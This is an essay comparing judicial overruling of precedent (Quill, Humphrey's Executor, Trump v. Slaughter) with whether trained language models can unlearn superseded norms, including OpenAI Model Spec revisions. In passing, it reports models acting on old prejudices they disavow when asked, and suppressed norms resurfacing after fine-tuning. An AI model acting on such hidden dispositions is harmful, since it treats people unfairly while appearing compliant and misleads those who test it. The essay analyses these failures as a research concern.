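# How courts overrule precedents, and whether trained AI models can unlearn norms that have been superseded

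## What it means for a court or a trained model to give up a norm

A norm is a standard for what people, or machines built to serve them, should do. Norms often go out of force when courts abandon their earlier rules, widely shared attitudes die out, or AI companies rewrite the rules for their products. But the old norm usually remains in law reports, novels, newspapers and archived web pages, often beside the norm that replaced it.

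A court that overrules an earlier decision declares that courts should no longer follow it, but the decision remains in the published record. A language model, the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, learns from books and web pages that include such decisions, and declaring a norm overruled does not by itself change what the model has learned. Whether a model can give up a norm, and what that would mean, depends on how courts and models come to hold norms.

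### Precedent

A precedent is an earlier judicial decision that later courts must or may follow. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges make much of the law this way. The duty to follow earlier decisions is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". Lower courts must follow the courts above them, so a ruling of the US Supreme Court on federal law binds every other court in the country. Courts also usually follow their own past decisions, though the Supreme Court may depart from one when it sees a special justification. Decisions from elsewhere can persuade a court without binding it. In civil-law countries such as France, codes and statutes are the main source of law and earlier decisions do not in theory bind anyone, but lower courts tend to follow the highest ones because people need to be able to predict the outcome of a case. Justice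 Louis Brandeis gave the classic defence of following precedent in 1932, when he wrote that in most matters it is more important to have a settled rule than to have the right one.

Only part of a decision binds. Lawyers call that part the holding and treat remarks that the result did not depend on as comment, which later courts may take or leave. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), for instance, the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a company collect tax on sales to the state's residents unless the company had a physical presence there, such as a shop, a warehouse or staff. Mail-order firms, and later online shops, built their businesses around that holding for 26 years. Then, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court overruled *Quill* and upheld a state law that made remote sellers collect the tax once they passed $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year. *Quill*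 lost its force that day without the change of a word in its text. (Not every old precedent goes so cleanly: lawyers were still fighting in 2025 over *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision on the President's power to dismiss the heads of agencies.)

### How a language model comes to hold a norm

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each possible token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. The computation uses numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

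Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training program takes passages from a vast corpus of web pages, books and other documents, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts the weights a little in whatever direction would have made those tokens more probable. The quantity it tries to make small is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

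where θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability the model gave that token after seeing the ones before it. The formula has no term for the date of a passage or the standing of its author, and none for whether anyone still accepts what the passage states. A tax handbook from 1995 that sets out the *Quill* rule pulls on the weights by the same procedure as a handbook from 2019 that sets out the *Wayfair* rule. A date can help only when it appears in the text and the model picks up the connection.

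A pretrained model continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. They usually add preference training, in which people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the program adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers teach most of their own rules at these later stages. The weights normally stay fixed after training ends, and the model contains little or no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

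Models "are not explicitly programmed but instead learn from a broad range of data" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024), so no one writes down a list of rules that a later editor could strike out. What a model has learned about sales tax is spread across a great many weights that also serve other purposes. To change it, a developer has to train the model again or alter the weights directly, and either may affect other things the model has learned.

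### What a model can retain

"The model still has the old rule" can mean several things, and it helps to pull them apart.

Knowing that a rule existed, believing that it is still in force, and being disposed to act on it are different things. A model knows that the *Quill* rule existed if it can correctly explain what *Quill* decided. It shows a belief that the rule is still in force when a user asks about the law today and it answers with the *Quill* rule. ("Belief" here means a pattern of answers that stays consistent across different wordings, whether or not models have beliefs in the way people do.) It shows a disposition to act on the rule when, for example, a shopkeeper asks for checkout software without mentioning *Quill* and the model writes code that charges tax only in states where the shop has a warehouse.

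A model can have one of these without the others. It might describe *Wayfair* accurately and still write the outdated checkout code. To find out what a model has retained, a tester needs to ask what the rule was, ask what it is now, and set a task where the rule applies but isn't named.

This kind of testing is easier for legal rules than for social attitudes, because a court changes a legal rule on a known date and writes down its replacement. Most white Americans in the 1950s disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and very few do now. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on such marriages in 1967, but the disapproval lasted for decades afterwards and faded at no particular moment. In surviving writing, it is mostly an assumption behind stories, advice columns and news reports, so a model can absorb it from text that never states it. The main concern with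 such attitudes is the model's disposition, because a model may describe an old prejudice accurately and reject it when asked, yet still act on it, as researchers found with prejudice against speakers of African American English.

A developer's own rules fall in between. They have an author and a date, like a judgment, but the author can change the text without changing the model. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since May 2024 and revised it repeatedly. The revision of October 29, 2026, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the text around five values. Under these values, a model should serve what people actually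 intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and take care over its work and those it affects. The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Style will now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

It is hard to say which norms OpenAI gave up that day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and noticed that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" no longer had their own sections, though he adds that they had not gone entirely. He thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat love of humanity as a matter of style. He also noticed that "Control and communicate side effects", which tells a model to minimize irreversible actions and disclose them, stayed in the document but dropped in rank. OpenAI added this rule in September 2025, according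 to its *Model Release Notes*. Until October 2026 the rule was at the root level, which neither users nor developers can override; now a user can set it aside with an explicit instruction. It has less authority than before, much as a precedent that binds the courts of one state can only persuade those of another.

OpenAI has dropped other guidance because models no longer needed it. Earlier versions of the Spec advised models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models were learning to do this in training without the advice. In August the company removed what it called "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", meaning models not trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI presumably still wants models to show their work. The removal of a rule from the Spec is therefore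 weak evidence that OpenAI wants the behaviour to stop, whereas an overruling leaves little doubt that the court wants the old holding out of use.

Older versions of the Model Spec remain on the web, as does the 2024 announcement, with its list of rules and sample answers. OpenAI placed the 2025 version in the public domain and said it would regularly publish new ones in a public repository (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). This is good for accountability, but it also makes it likely that some future model's training corpus will contain several versions of the Spec, along with years of commentary on each.

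A new version of the Spec also leaves existing models unchanged. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for human readers, aims it up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and concedes that training may lag behind the text. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same admission about the October revision. Newer models comply with the Spec better than older ones, and OpenAI attributes a small part of the gap to having judged the older models by more recent policies. Some of the older models' measured failures were therefore probably behavior that followed rules OpenAI had since changed.

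OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution together with case law, and argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. That seems right about the document, but a model's weights contain no record of changes to the rules, so nobody can inspect them to find which version of a rule a given answer came from.

### Removal, suppression and loss of authority

There are three quite different conditions in which a model might be said to have given up a norm.

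*Removal* means that nobody can recover the old norm from the model more easily than from a model that never learned it. *Suppression* means that the old norm no longer appears in ordinary answers but remains in the model and can reappear. *Loss of authority* means that the model retains the old norm and can identify when it applied, but no longer applies it to questions about the present. An overruled precedent has lost authority in this sense, which is the result the law aims for.

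In 2026, a user might ask a model whether a state can make an online shop with no physical presence there collect the state's sales tax, and whether it could have done so in 2015. The model might answer as follows.

| Condition of the *Quill* rule | The law today | The law in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | "Yes, if the shop sells enough there." | "Yes, I know of no different rule for that year." |
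| Suppressed | "Yes, if the shop sells enough there." | "Yes, online shops have to collect the tax." |
| Without authority | "Yes, if the shop sells enough there. The Supreme Court has allowed this since 2018." | "No. *Quill* was still the law, and it protected sellers with no physical presence in the state." |

All three models answer correctly about today's law, so they would all pass a test that covers only current law. The question about 2015 exposes two of them, but it does not distinguish removal from suppression. It might even miss suppression, since some training would leave a model able to recite the old rule when a user asks for history. A tester can distinguish the two with a relearning test, which involves briefly retraining the model on related material, such as 1990s tax bulletins that never state the *Quill* rule, and measuring how much of the rule comes back. If much more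 returns than in a model that never learned the rule but received the same retraining, the rule had been suppressed rather than removed.

Real models may not fit neatly under one heading. A model that answers both questions perfectly but then writes checkout code that follows *Quill* no longer treats the rule as authoritative in conversation, but is still disposed to act on it.

A suppressed norm can return without anyone intending it. An accounting firm might buy a model whose developer has tested it on current tax law, then fine-tune it on the firm's own files, many of them from before 2018. If the developer's training only suppressed the *Quill* rule, the rule may then reappear in the model's advice to clients. The firm taught the model nothing about *Quill* and has no reason to check for it. A suppressed prejudice that returned this way would do more harm and be harder to notice, because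 there is no statute to check the output against.

Removal has the opposite drawback, because a model may still need the old rule. The statute at issue in *Wayfair* barred South Dakota from applying the new duty to sales made before the law took effect, so *Quill* still governs a dispute over a remote seller's sales there in 2015. A model without any trace of *Quill* would get that dispute wrong, and could not explain why so many retailers once avoided having staff or warehouses in certain states. It would also struggle to understand *Wayfair*, much of which is an argument against *Quill*. Removal is also hard to maintain, because a decision that ends a rule usually has to restate it, and a model trained on the new decision learns the old rule again.

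Something similar holds for developers' rules. OpenAI's 2024 draft of the Model Spec instructed models not to try to change anyone's mind. Its ideal reply to a user who insists that the Earth is flat was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI has since revised its guidance on objectivity and, in August 2026, on false premises. Someone who uses a model to review conversations from 2024 needs it to know the old default and that it no longer applies. Otherwise, the model would mistake a reply that followed OpenAI's guidance at the time for a malfunction.

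## How a court overrules a precedent

In 1935, the US Supreme Court held in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* that Congress could require the President to have a good reason for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. By then the Justices had been casting doubt on its reasoning for almost forty years, but lower courts had kept applying it, as American law required.

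### The 1935 decision

The FTC's founding statute let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to remove William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner with five years left in his term. Humphrey refused to resign, so Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

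Roosevelt had a precedent on his side in *Myers v. United States* (1926), where the Court had held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice William Howard Taft had written in sweeping terms about the President's control of executive officers. In 1935 the Court distinguished *Myers* rather than overruling it. The Justices reasoned that a postmaster was a purely executive officer, whereas the FTC assisted Congress by investigating and by filling in the details of a statute, and assisted the courts by working out remedies in antitrust cases. They called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". They also disapproved anything in Taft's opinion that was inconsistent with this reasoning, which left *Myers* standing for little more than the rule about postmasters.

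The House of Representatives responded to the decision within weeks by amending the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to give the board's members the same protection, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Over the following decades, Congress set up dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

### Doubts without an overruling

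The Court applied *Humphrey's* to one more commission in 1958 and did not return to the subject until *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigates senior officials. Seven Justices upheld the limits on dismissing her, and only Antonin Scalia dissented. The result supported *Humphrey's*, but the reasoning supported it less, because the majority gave up the "quasi" labels as the test and conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, "at least to some degree". Scalia wrote that his colleagues had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". Lawyers never agreed on what *Morrison* had done. In 2026 Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the footnote as proof that *Humphrey's* failed its own test, while Sotomayor read *Morrison* as having "applied and expanded" *Humphrey's*.

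The Court then narrowed *Humphrey's* in a series of decisions. In 2010 it struck down an arrangement in which one protected body supervised another, which put two layers of protection between the President and the lower officials. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director. Both times the Court declined to extend *Humphrey's* to a new situation but left it in place for agencies led by several members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), between 2010 and 2024 the Court came to describe the President's removal power as "unrestricted" and "exclusive", and to treat *Humphrey's* as an exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power. The Court also said that the 1935 view of the FTC had "not withstood the test of time".

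In *Seila Law* itself, however, Roberts suggested that Congress could repair the Bureau by giving it several heads instead of one. That advice makes sense only if *Humphrey's* was still good law. Anyone who judged by the tone of the 2020 opinion would have concluded that the old rule was gone, and would have been wrong about the FTC for another six years. A language model trained on such opinions faces the same ambiguity.

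### Why the lower courts kept following it

A court can overrule its own decisions and those of the courts beneath it. Each state's highest court, not the US Supreme Court, has final authority on that state's law. Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three judges, who must follow earlier panels' decisions, though the full court can overrule those decisions. A court may not overrule a higher court's precedent, even when the higher court's later decisions have removed almost all support for it.

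The standard illustration is *State Oil v. Khan* (1997). In 1968 the Supreme Court had held that a supplier automatically broke antitrust law if it capped the price its dealers could charge. Barkat Khan, who ran a petrol station in Illinois, sued his supplier over a contract that effectively capped his prices. Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, criticized the 1968 decision at length but applied it. The Supreme Court unanimously overruled the 1968 decision and added that Posner's court had been right to follow it, since only the Supreme Court may overrule a Supreme Court precedent.

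*Agostini v. Felton*, from the same year, defines the duty more precisely. Twelve years earlier, the Court had barred New York City from sending public-school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons, but its later decisions on religion had undercut that ruling. The city asked the trial judge to lift the ban, and he refused. The Supreme Court lifted it but agreed that the judge had been required to refuse. A lower court must follow a precedent that directly controls a case, even if the precedent's reasoning conflicts with a newer line of decisions.

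Judges therefore sometimes give judgments they think are wrong, and a litigant with a good argument may have to lose twice before reaching the Supreme Court, the only court that can accept it. It would probably be worse if the thirteen federal appeals courts each had to guess when the Justices no longer supported a precedent, because federal law would then differ from one part of the country to another until the Justices stepped in.

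The duty came under strain in 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed dozens of officials whom statutes protected from removal, arguing that the statutes were unconstitutional. A trial judge reinstated one of them, Gwynne Wilcox of the NLRB, and the full Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that order, citing the Supreme Court's "repeated and recent statements" that *Humphrey's* remained a precedent. The Supreme Court suspended the order in May, writing that the government would probably be able to show that the NLRB exercises considerable executive power. In July it also suspended an order reinstating members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and it told lower courts to take its interim orders into account in similar cases.

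When Rebecca Slaughter's case reached the D.C. Circuit, the binding precedent, *Humphrey's*, favored her, but recent emergency orders hinted at the opposite result. Trump had dismissed her from the FTC in March 2025, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and a trial judge had ordered her reinstatement. The appeals panel again declined to intervene, over a dissent by Judge Neomi Rao, and found that the government had "no likelihood of success" on appeal. *Humphrey's* was itself a case about the FTC, so it applied directly to Slaughter, whatever the NLRB order implied about other agencies.

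The Supreme Court suspended this order too, took the case before the appeals court had finished with it, and asked the parties to argue whether it should overrule *Humphrey's*. Slaughter was therefore out of office for the last nine months in which *Humphrey's* was law, even though the President could not remove her under that rule. Justice Elena Kagan had already objected that the majority was using emergency orders to revise the law. Her objection has force, because interim orders come after little argument and often with little explanation. Formally, *Humphrey's* still bound the lower courts until June 29, 2026, and the judges who followed it did what *Agostini* requires. The Supreme Court still reversed the judgment that had favoured Slaughter. Reversing a judgment changes the outcome of that case, while overruling a precedent changes the standing of an earlier case, so a higher court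 can reverse a judge who correctly applied a precedent that it then overrules.

### The overruling and the reasons for it

Most of Roberts's opinion is about whether *Humphrey's* was right. He argued that the Constitution vests the executive power in one President, and that the First Congress accepted in 1789 that this power included dismissing subordinates. He then reduced *Humphrey's* to the observation that an agency with no executive power at all need not answer to the President. He overruled the case only then, writing, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

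The Justices are not supposed to overrule a decision just because they disagree with it. In a survey of how the Court treats constitutional precedent, the Congressional Research Service identifies five factors the Justices have weighed, and notes that they have never given a complete list or explained how much each factor counts. Roberts named four of the five in his opinion, and Sotomayor, writing also for Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, contested every one.

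*Quality of reasoning.* Roberts wrote that an agency that investigates companies and takes them to court is executing the law, and that the prefix "quasi" only hid this. He quoted a 1952 opinion in which Justice Robert Jackson compared the word to a bedspread pulled over an unmade bed. Sotomayor replied that the "quasi" terms were old and had a settled legal meaning. She added that James Madison had argued in 1789 that an executive officer whose work resembles a judge's might need some independence from the President.

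*Consistency with related decisions.* Since 1958 the Court had held that suing to enforce a statute and making rules under one are executive tasks. Roberts concluded that keeping *Humphrey's* would mean departing from almost everything the Court had since decided on the subject. Sotomayor answered that each of the later removal cases had left *Humphrey's* in force. Both descriptions seem accurate, since the later cases dropped its reasoning but kept its holding. But inconsistency with later decisions is weaker evidence against a precedent than it looks when the Court itself created the inconsistency. Roberts wrote the main opinions in the 2010 and 2020 cases he cited against *Humphrey's*.

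On workability, Roberts listed the different ways lower-court judges and lawyers had read the decision. Some thought it covered every multi-member commission, while others thought it covered only those balanced between the parties, those with a little executive power, or those closely resembling the FTC of 1935. Sotomayor blamed most of this confusion on the emergency orders of the previous year or so. She noted that between 1935 and those orders, only one dispute about such a commission had reached the Court. Her evidence looks stronger on this point, although disputes may have been scarce partly because Presidents seldom tried to dismiss commissioners.

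Changed facts are the consideration that Roberts did not list, though they can be a powerful reason to overrule a precedent. When the Court rejected racial segregation in schools, it relied partly on a new understanding of the harm that segregation did to children, and the growth of online shopping helped persuade it to overrule *Quill* on sales tax. In *Slaughter*, the government argued that the FTC had become a different kind of agency, and Roberts observed that it now administers some 80 statutes. Sotomayor answered that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935. Roberts did not really need the point, because in his view the FTC was already exercising executive power in 1935, which means *Humphrey's* was wrong from the start rather than a sound decision that became outdated.

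The two sides disagreed most about reliance. Congress had designed a large part of the federal government around *Humphrey's*. Roberts did not deny this, but he held that such reliance doesn't count, because one branch of government cannot gain another's power by exercising it for a long time. Sotomayor thought this got the doctrine backwards, because the purpose of following precedent is to protect people who relied on a decision that later judges think mistaken. Correct decisions don't need that protection, so if error made reliance illegitimate, reliance could never save a precedent. A narrower version of Roberts's position is easier to defend, namely that a legislature that used a decision to enlarge its own powers has a weaker reliance claim than a business that signed contracts based on one.

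Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with Roberts but wrote separately about a different consequence of reliance. Congress had given the commissions wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, quite possibly because the President could not direct them. The commissions still have those powers, and the President can now direct them. Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back. Abolishing the 1935 rule therefore could not restore the government of 1934, because Congress had since passed too many statutes that relied on the rule.

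### What the Court left open

*Slaughter* settled less than its language might suggest. The Supreme Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power or to rule yet on specialist courts such as the Tax Court. It did not explicitly address officials appointed by department heads, though Sotomayor feared that its reasoning would extend to them and perhaps to ordinary civil servants.

Other decisions depended on *Humphrey's*. One of them, *Wiener v. United States* (1958), protected a commission that only judged claims for wartime suffering, and it relied directly on what the Court called the philosophy of *Humphrey's*. *Wiener* has not been overruled, so under *Agostini* a lower court faced with a near-identical body should presumably still follow it, even though the precedent it mainly relied on is gone.

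The most obvious gap was the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose governors have similar protection. The Court had been setting it apart for a year. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quotes the interim order that described it as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the early national banks. It also quotes Kagan's reply, in which she called the order a "puzzle" and said the Fed's independence had the same legal foundations as that of the other agencies.

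The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day as *Slaughter*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Justices voted five to four to uphold the governors' protection against removal without cause. They also let Cook stay in her post while the case continues, because the President had not given her notice and a hearing (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Roberts wrote this opinion too, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. He relied on history, reasoning that the founding generation had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States away from presidential control and that the Federal Reserve follows in their tradition.

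Within hours, the Court had made the first exception to its new rule. The government had not even challenged the protection in *Cook*, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. Clarence Thomas would have either left the question undecided or applied *Slaughter* and struck the protection down. Sotomayor joined the result in *Cook*, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she asked why only agencies with some influence on monetary policy should benefit from the founders' distrust of political interference. That history is real, but it is not obvious why it should exempt one agency from a rule that Roberts derived from the nature of executive power.

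### Distinguishing, narrowing and silent overruling

The Court could have decided *Slaughter* without overruling anything, and Roberts had nearly done so before he used the word "overrule". The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justices often avoid deciding whether to overrule a precedent by distinguishing or limiting it instead. The easiest way to tell overruling, distinguishing and limiting apart is to ask what a court should do in a later case exactly like the old one.

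When a court distinguishes a precedent, it finds that the case before it is different, and courts should still follow the precedent in cases like the original. In *Humphrey's*, the Supreme Court said in 1935 that an FTC commissioner was different from a postmaster, and a President could still dismiss postmasters the next day. Any court can distinguish a precedent, however junior, because doing so leaves the precedent unchanged. Narrowing goes further, by reading the precedent to cover less than people had thought. *Seila Law* narrowed *Humphrey's* in 2020 so that it no longer protected agencies with a single head. A case exactly like *Humphrey's* would still have come out the same way that year, but an overruling changes that result. Such a case did later arise, involving the same agency and the same words in the same statute, so the D.C. Circuit had little room to depart from the precedent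 and the Supreme Court had to say openly that it was overruling it.

Sometimes a court overrules a precedent without saying so, by deciding cases in a way that nobody can reconcile with it. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), about a football coach who prayed on the field after games, Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Court had "long ago abandoned" a 1971 test for when the government unlawfully favours religion. No earlier majority had announced this, and the appeals court in that case had relied on a version of the test. Silent overruling leaves everyone else unsure which rule applies, and *Agostini* limits this uncertainty only by barring lower courts from concluding for themselves that a precedent has been overruled. It also causes problems for anyone compiling a citator, the index lawyers use to check whether a decision is still good law.

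### The House of Lords gives itself permission

For most of the twentieth century, Britain's highest court could not overrule its own precedents as the US Supreme Court did in *Slaughter*. In 1898 the House of Lords, whose senior judges then heard final appeals, held that its own past decisions bound it absolutely. If a decision was wrong, only Parliament could change the law. To avoid an unwelcome precedent, the judges had to distinguish it from the case before them, sometimes on thin grounds.

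The Law Lords ended this on July 26, 1966, with the Practice Statement, which Lord Chancellor Gardiner read out on behalf of them all. They would still treat earlier decisions as normally binding but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so", because rigid adherence could cause injustice and hold back the law's development. They promised to bear in mind the danger of retroactively upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. This corresponds to the American reliance factor. The statement includes none of the other American factors, so on paper it gives the judges more discretion. In practice they used it sparingly. In one of the quicker uses, in 1986, the Lords departed from a criminal-law decision they had made the year before.

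The Statement applied only to the House of Lords. When the Court of Appeal declared in 1971 that a Lords decision on punitive damages was mistaken and told trial judges to ignore it, the Lords rebuked it sharply and insisted that lower courts accept the decisions of higher ones. Britain therefore has much the same rule as the United States, where the top court may overrule its own precedents and lower courts must follow them until it does. The UK Supreme Court, which took over from the Lords in 2009, has kept the practice.

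### How often it happens

The Library of Congress keeps the official list of overruled Supreme Court decisions, which includes a decision only if a later majority explicitly overruled it or used equivalent language. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, published in April 2026, compared this list with a database of all the Court's rulings up to the term that began in October 2024. Of 29,202 rulings, 236 (about 0.8%) overruled an earlier decision, the first in 1810. The rate was highest in the twenty terms from 1965, at 2.1%, and was 1.4% (21 of 1,471 rulings) in the latest twenty.

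These percentages make overruling look rarer than it is for a litigant who seeks it, because in most cases no party asks the Court to overrule anything. A better denominator would be the cases in which a party did ask, but Pew did not count those. The list also omits precedents that the Court narrowed without overruling. *Humphrey's* was not on it when Pew did its count, though by Roberts's account little of the decision remained.

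A precedent's age gives it limited protection from being overruled. Overruled decisions had lasted about 29 years on average, and more than half had lasted fewer than 25. In the latest twenty terms, the average was around 38 years. At 91, *Humphrey's* was unusually old, but ten decisions had stood for a century or more before the Court overruled them. Criminal procedure accounts for 27% of the overruling decisions but only 11% of all decisions, so some parts of the law are much less settled than others.

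### Stability against correction

Leaving a doubtful precedent alone lets people plan around a known rule and saves courts the time of hearing every point argued afresh. Justice Lewis Powell warned that without precedent the Constitution would be "nothing more than what five Justices say it is". A judge who follows a decision she dislikes gives the public some reason to believe that her other decisions rest on law.

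The argument for overruling is that a wrong decision keeps doing harm for as long as it stands. Congress can pass a new statute if the Supreme Court misreads an old one, but correcting a misreading of the Constitution takes an amendment unless the Court overrules itself. The Congressional Research Service counts only five Supreme Court precedents that amendments have undone. This is why the Justices say that precedent has less force in constitutional cases. Some go further and argue that a judge's duty is to the Constitution and not to earlier judges' mistakes about it.

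Few have acted on that view consistently. Scalia, who read the Constitution according to its original meaning, doubted that a long line of decisions applying the Bill of Rights to the states was right, but he accepted them because they were "both long established and narrowly limited". The view is also difficult to apply in practice, because legislatures build whole institutions on constitutional decisions. Errors in these decisions may be the hardest for anyone but the court to correct, so keeping them does the most harm, but so does removing them.

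The doctrine may not restrain the Justices much. In *Slaughter*, the six Justices appointed by Republican presidents voted to overrule the precedent, and the three appointed by Democrats voted to keep it. *A President Unbound*, an article on the *California Law Review* website, criticises the majority for giving precedent little, if any, weight. The opinion partly supports this criticism. Its discussion of the factors takes up about four of its thirty-six pages, and every factor favoured the result that Roberts had already reached on other grounds. Factors with no fixed weights will rarely stop five Justices who are sure that a decision is wrong, though they do oblige those Justices to answer the objections in public.

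Roberts answered the charge that he was careless with precedent by writing that the dissenters would cast *Myers* aside "without a second thought", even though it was nine years older than *Humphrey's*. Sotomayor replied that the Court had narrowed *Myers* in 1935 and kept it narrow for decades. Each side could claim to be following precedent, but they disagreed about which of the two decisions the Court should have stopped following.

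## What happens to the old rule after it is overruled

*Humphrey's Executor* lost its authority when *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled it, but it is still in volume 295 of the *United States Reports*, with no printed warning that it was overruled. Lawyers and historians can still cite it as history, and a future litigant can quote it when asking the Court to change its mind again. The result of the original lawsuit normally stands too, because an overruling does not reopen cases that ended long ago.

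When a court overrules a precedent, some people may already have paid taxes, signed contracts or gone to prison under the old rule. A court then has to decide whether the old rule or the new one applies to them. In American courts, the answer depends on the kind of case and how far it has progressed.

### Which rule governs past events

In the 1980s, 23 states taxed the pensions of retired federal employees more heavily than those of retired state employees. In 1989, in a case from Michigan, the Supreme Court held that states could not do this. Virginia changed its tax law for the future, but 421 federal retirees also sought refunds of the tax they had already paid. The Virginia courts refused, relying on the test from *Chevron Oil v. Huson* (1971). That test let a court apply a decision only to the future after weighing how new the decision was, whether applying it to past events would serve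 its purpose, and how unfair doing so would be.

The Supreme Court reversed them in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that once the Court applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, the rule has "full retroactive effect in all cases still open on direct review", whether the events came before or after the decision. A case is open on direct review while the losing side can still pursue ordinary appeals. The retirees did not automatically get a refund, because Virginia could perhaps satisfy the Constitution by showing that it had given them a fair way to contest the tax before paying it.

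The principle also covers overrulings, although the 1989 decision had not overruled anything. Rhodes (2022), in *Loving Retroactivity*, describes a continuing dispute over *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that opened civil marriage to same-sex couples. If a man claims a widower's share of his partner's property, arguing that the two were in effect married in 2010, a court has to decide whether the 2015 decision applies to that year. Rhodes argues that it does in any pending case, even though the state did not recognise such marriages at the time.

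Justices Antonin Scalia and Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed in *Harper* about whether overruling a precedent changes the law. O'Connor, dissenting, wrote that "when the Court changes its mind, the law changes with it". On that view, the old rule was the law until the Court overruled it. Scalia replied by citing the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a judge who rejects an absurd or unjust precedent declares that it was never law. Scalia also called the practice of limiting new rules to the future a "handmaid of judicial activism", because he thought it made old rules easier for courts to abandon.

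Courts can confine a new rule to the future in two ways. Under pure prospectivity, the court does not apply the rule even to the parties before it. Under selective prospectivity, it applies the rule to those parties but not to other people whose disputes are equally old. *Harper* rules out selective prospectivity for federal law. In her dissent, published by the O'Connor Institute, O'Connor maintained that no decision had ruled out pure prospectivity.

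The classic case of pure prospectivity came from Montana. In 1921 the state's highest court ruled in *Doney* that a company could recover freight charges if the state's railway commission later found the approved rate unreasonable. Between 1926 and 1928, Sunburst Oil & Refining shipped petroleum distillate at a rate that assumed a gallon weighed 7.4 pounds. The true weight was at most 6.6 pounds, so Sunburst was paying for about 12% more weight than it sent. The commission agreed that the rate was excessive, and Sunburst sued for the difference. The court declared that *Doney* was wrong and that it would not follow the case in future, but it still ordered the refund because *Doney* had been the law when Sunburst shipped the oil.

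In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst* (1932), the railway complained that it had lost under a rule the state court had just overruled. Justice Benjamin Cardozo answered that the US Constitution "has no voice upon the subject". According to the opinion on FindLaw, a state may treat its overruled decisions as "law none the less for intermediate transactions", or it may apply the new rule retroactively. States still have that choice for their own law. *Retroactivity and Restraint* reports that federal courts accepted prospective rulings in the 1930s and used them heavily from the 1960s, but that the practice fell out of favour in the 1980s and the Supreme Court strictly curtailed it in the 1990s.

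### Final convictions

In criminal cases, a new rule of procedure applies to every defendant whose appeal is still open. Once the appeals end, the conviction is final, but a prisoner can still ask a federal court to examine whether the imprisonment is lawful, a process called collateral review. In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), the Supreme Court announced that new rules would generally not help prisoners at this stage. *Standards For Retroactive Application Based Upon Groundbreaking Supreme Court Decisions* (Wallace, 2004) gives the two exceptions as they then stood: rules that put some kind of conduct beyond the state's power to punish, and "watershed" rules of procedure, on which the basic fairness of a trial depends.

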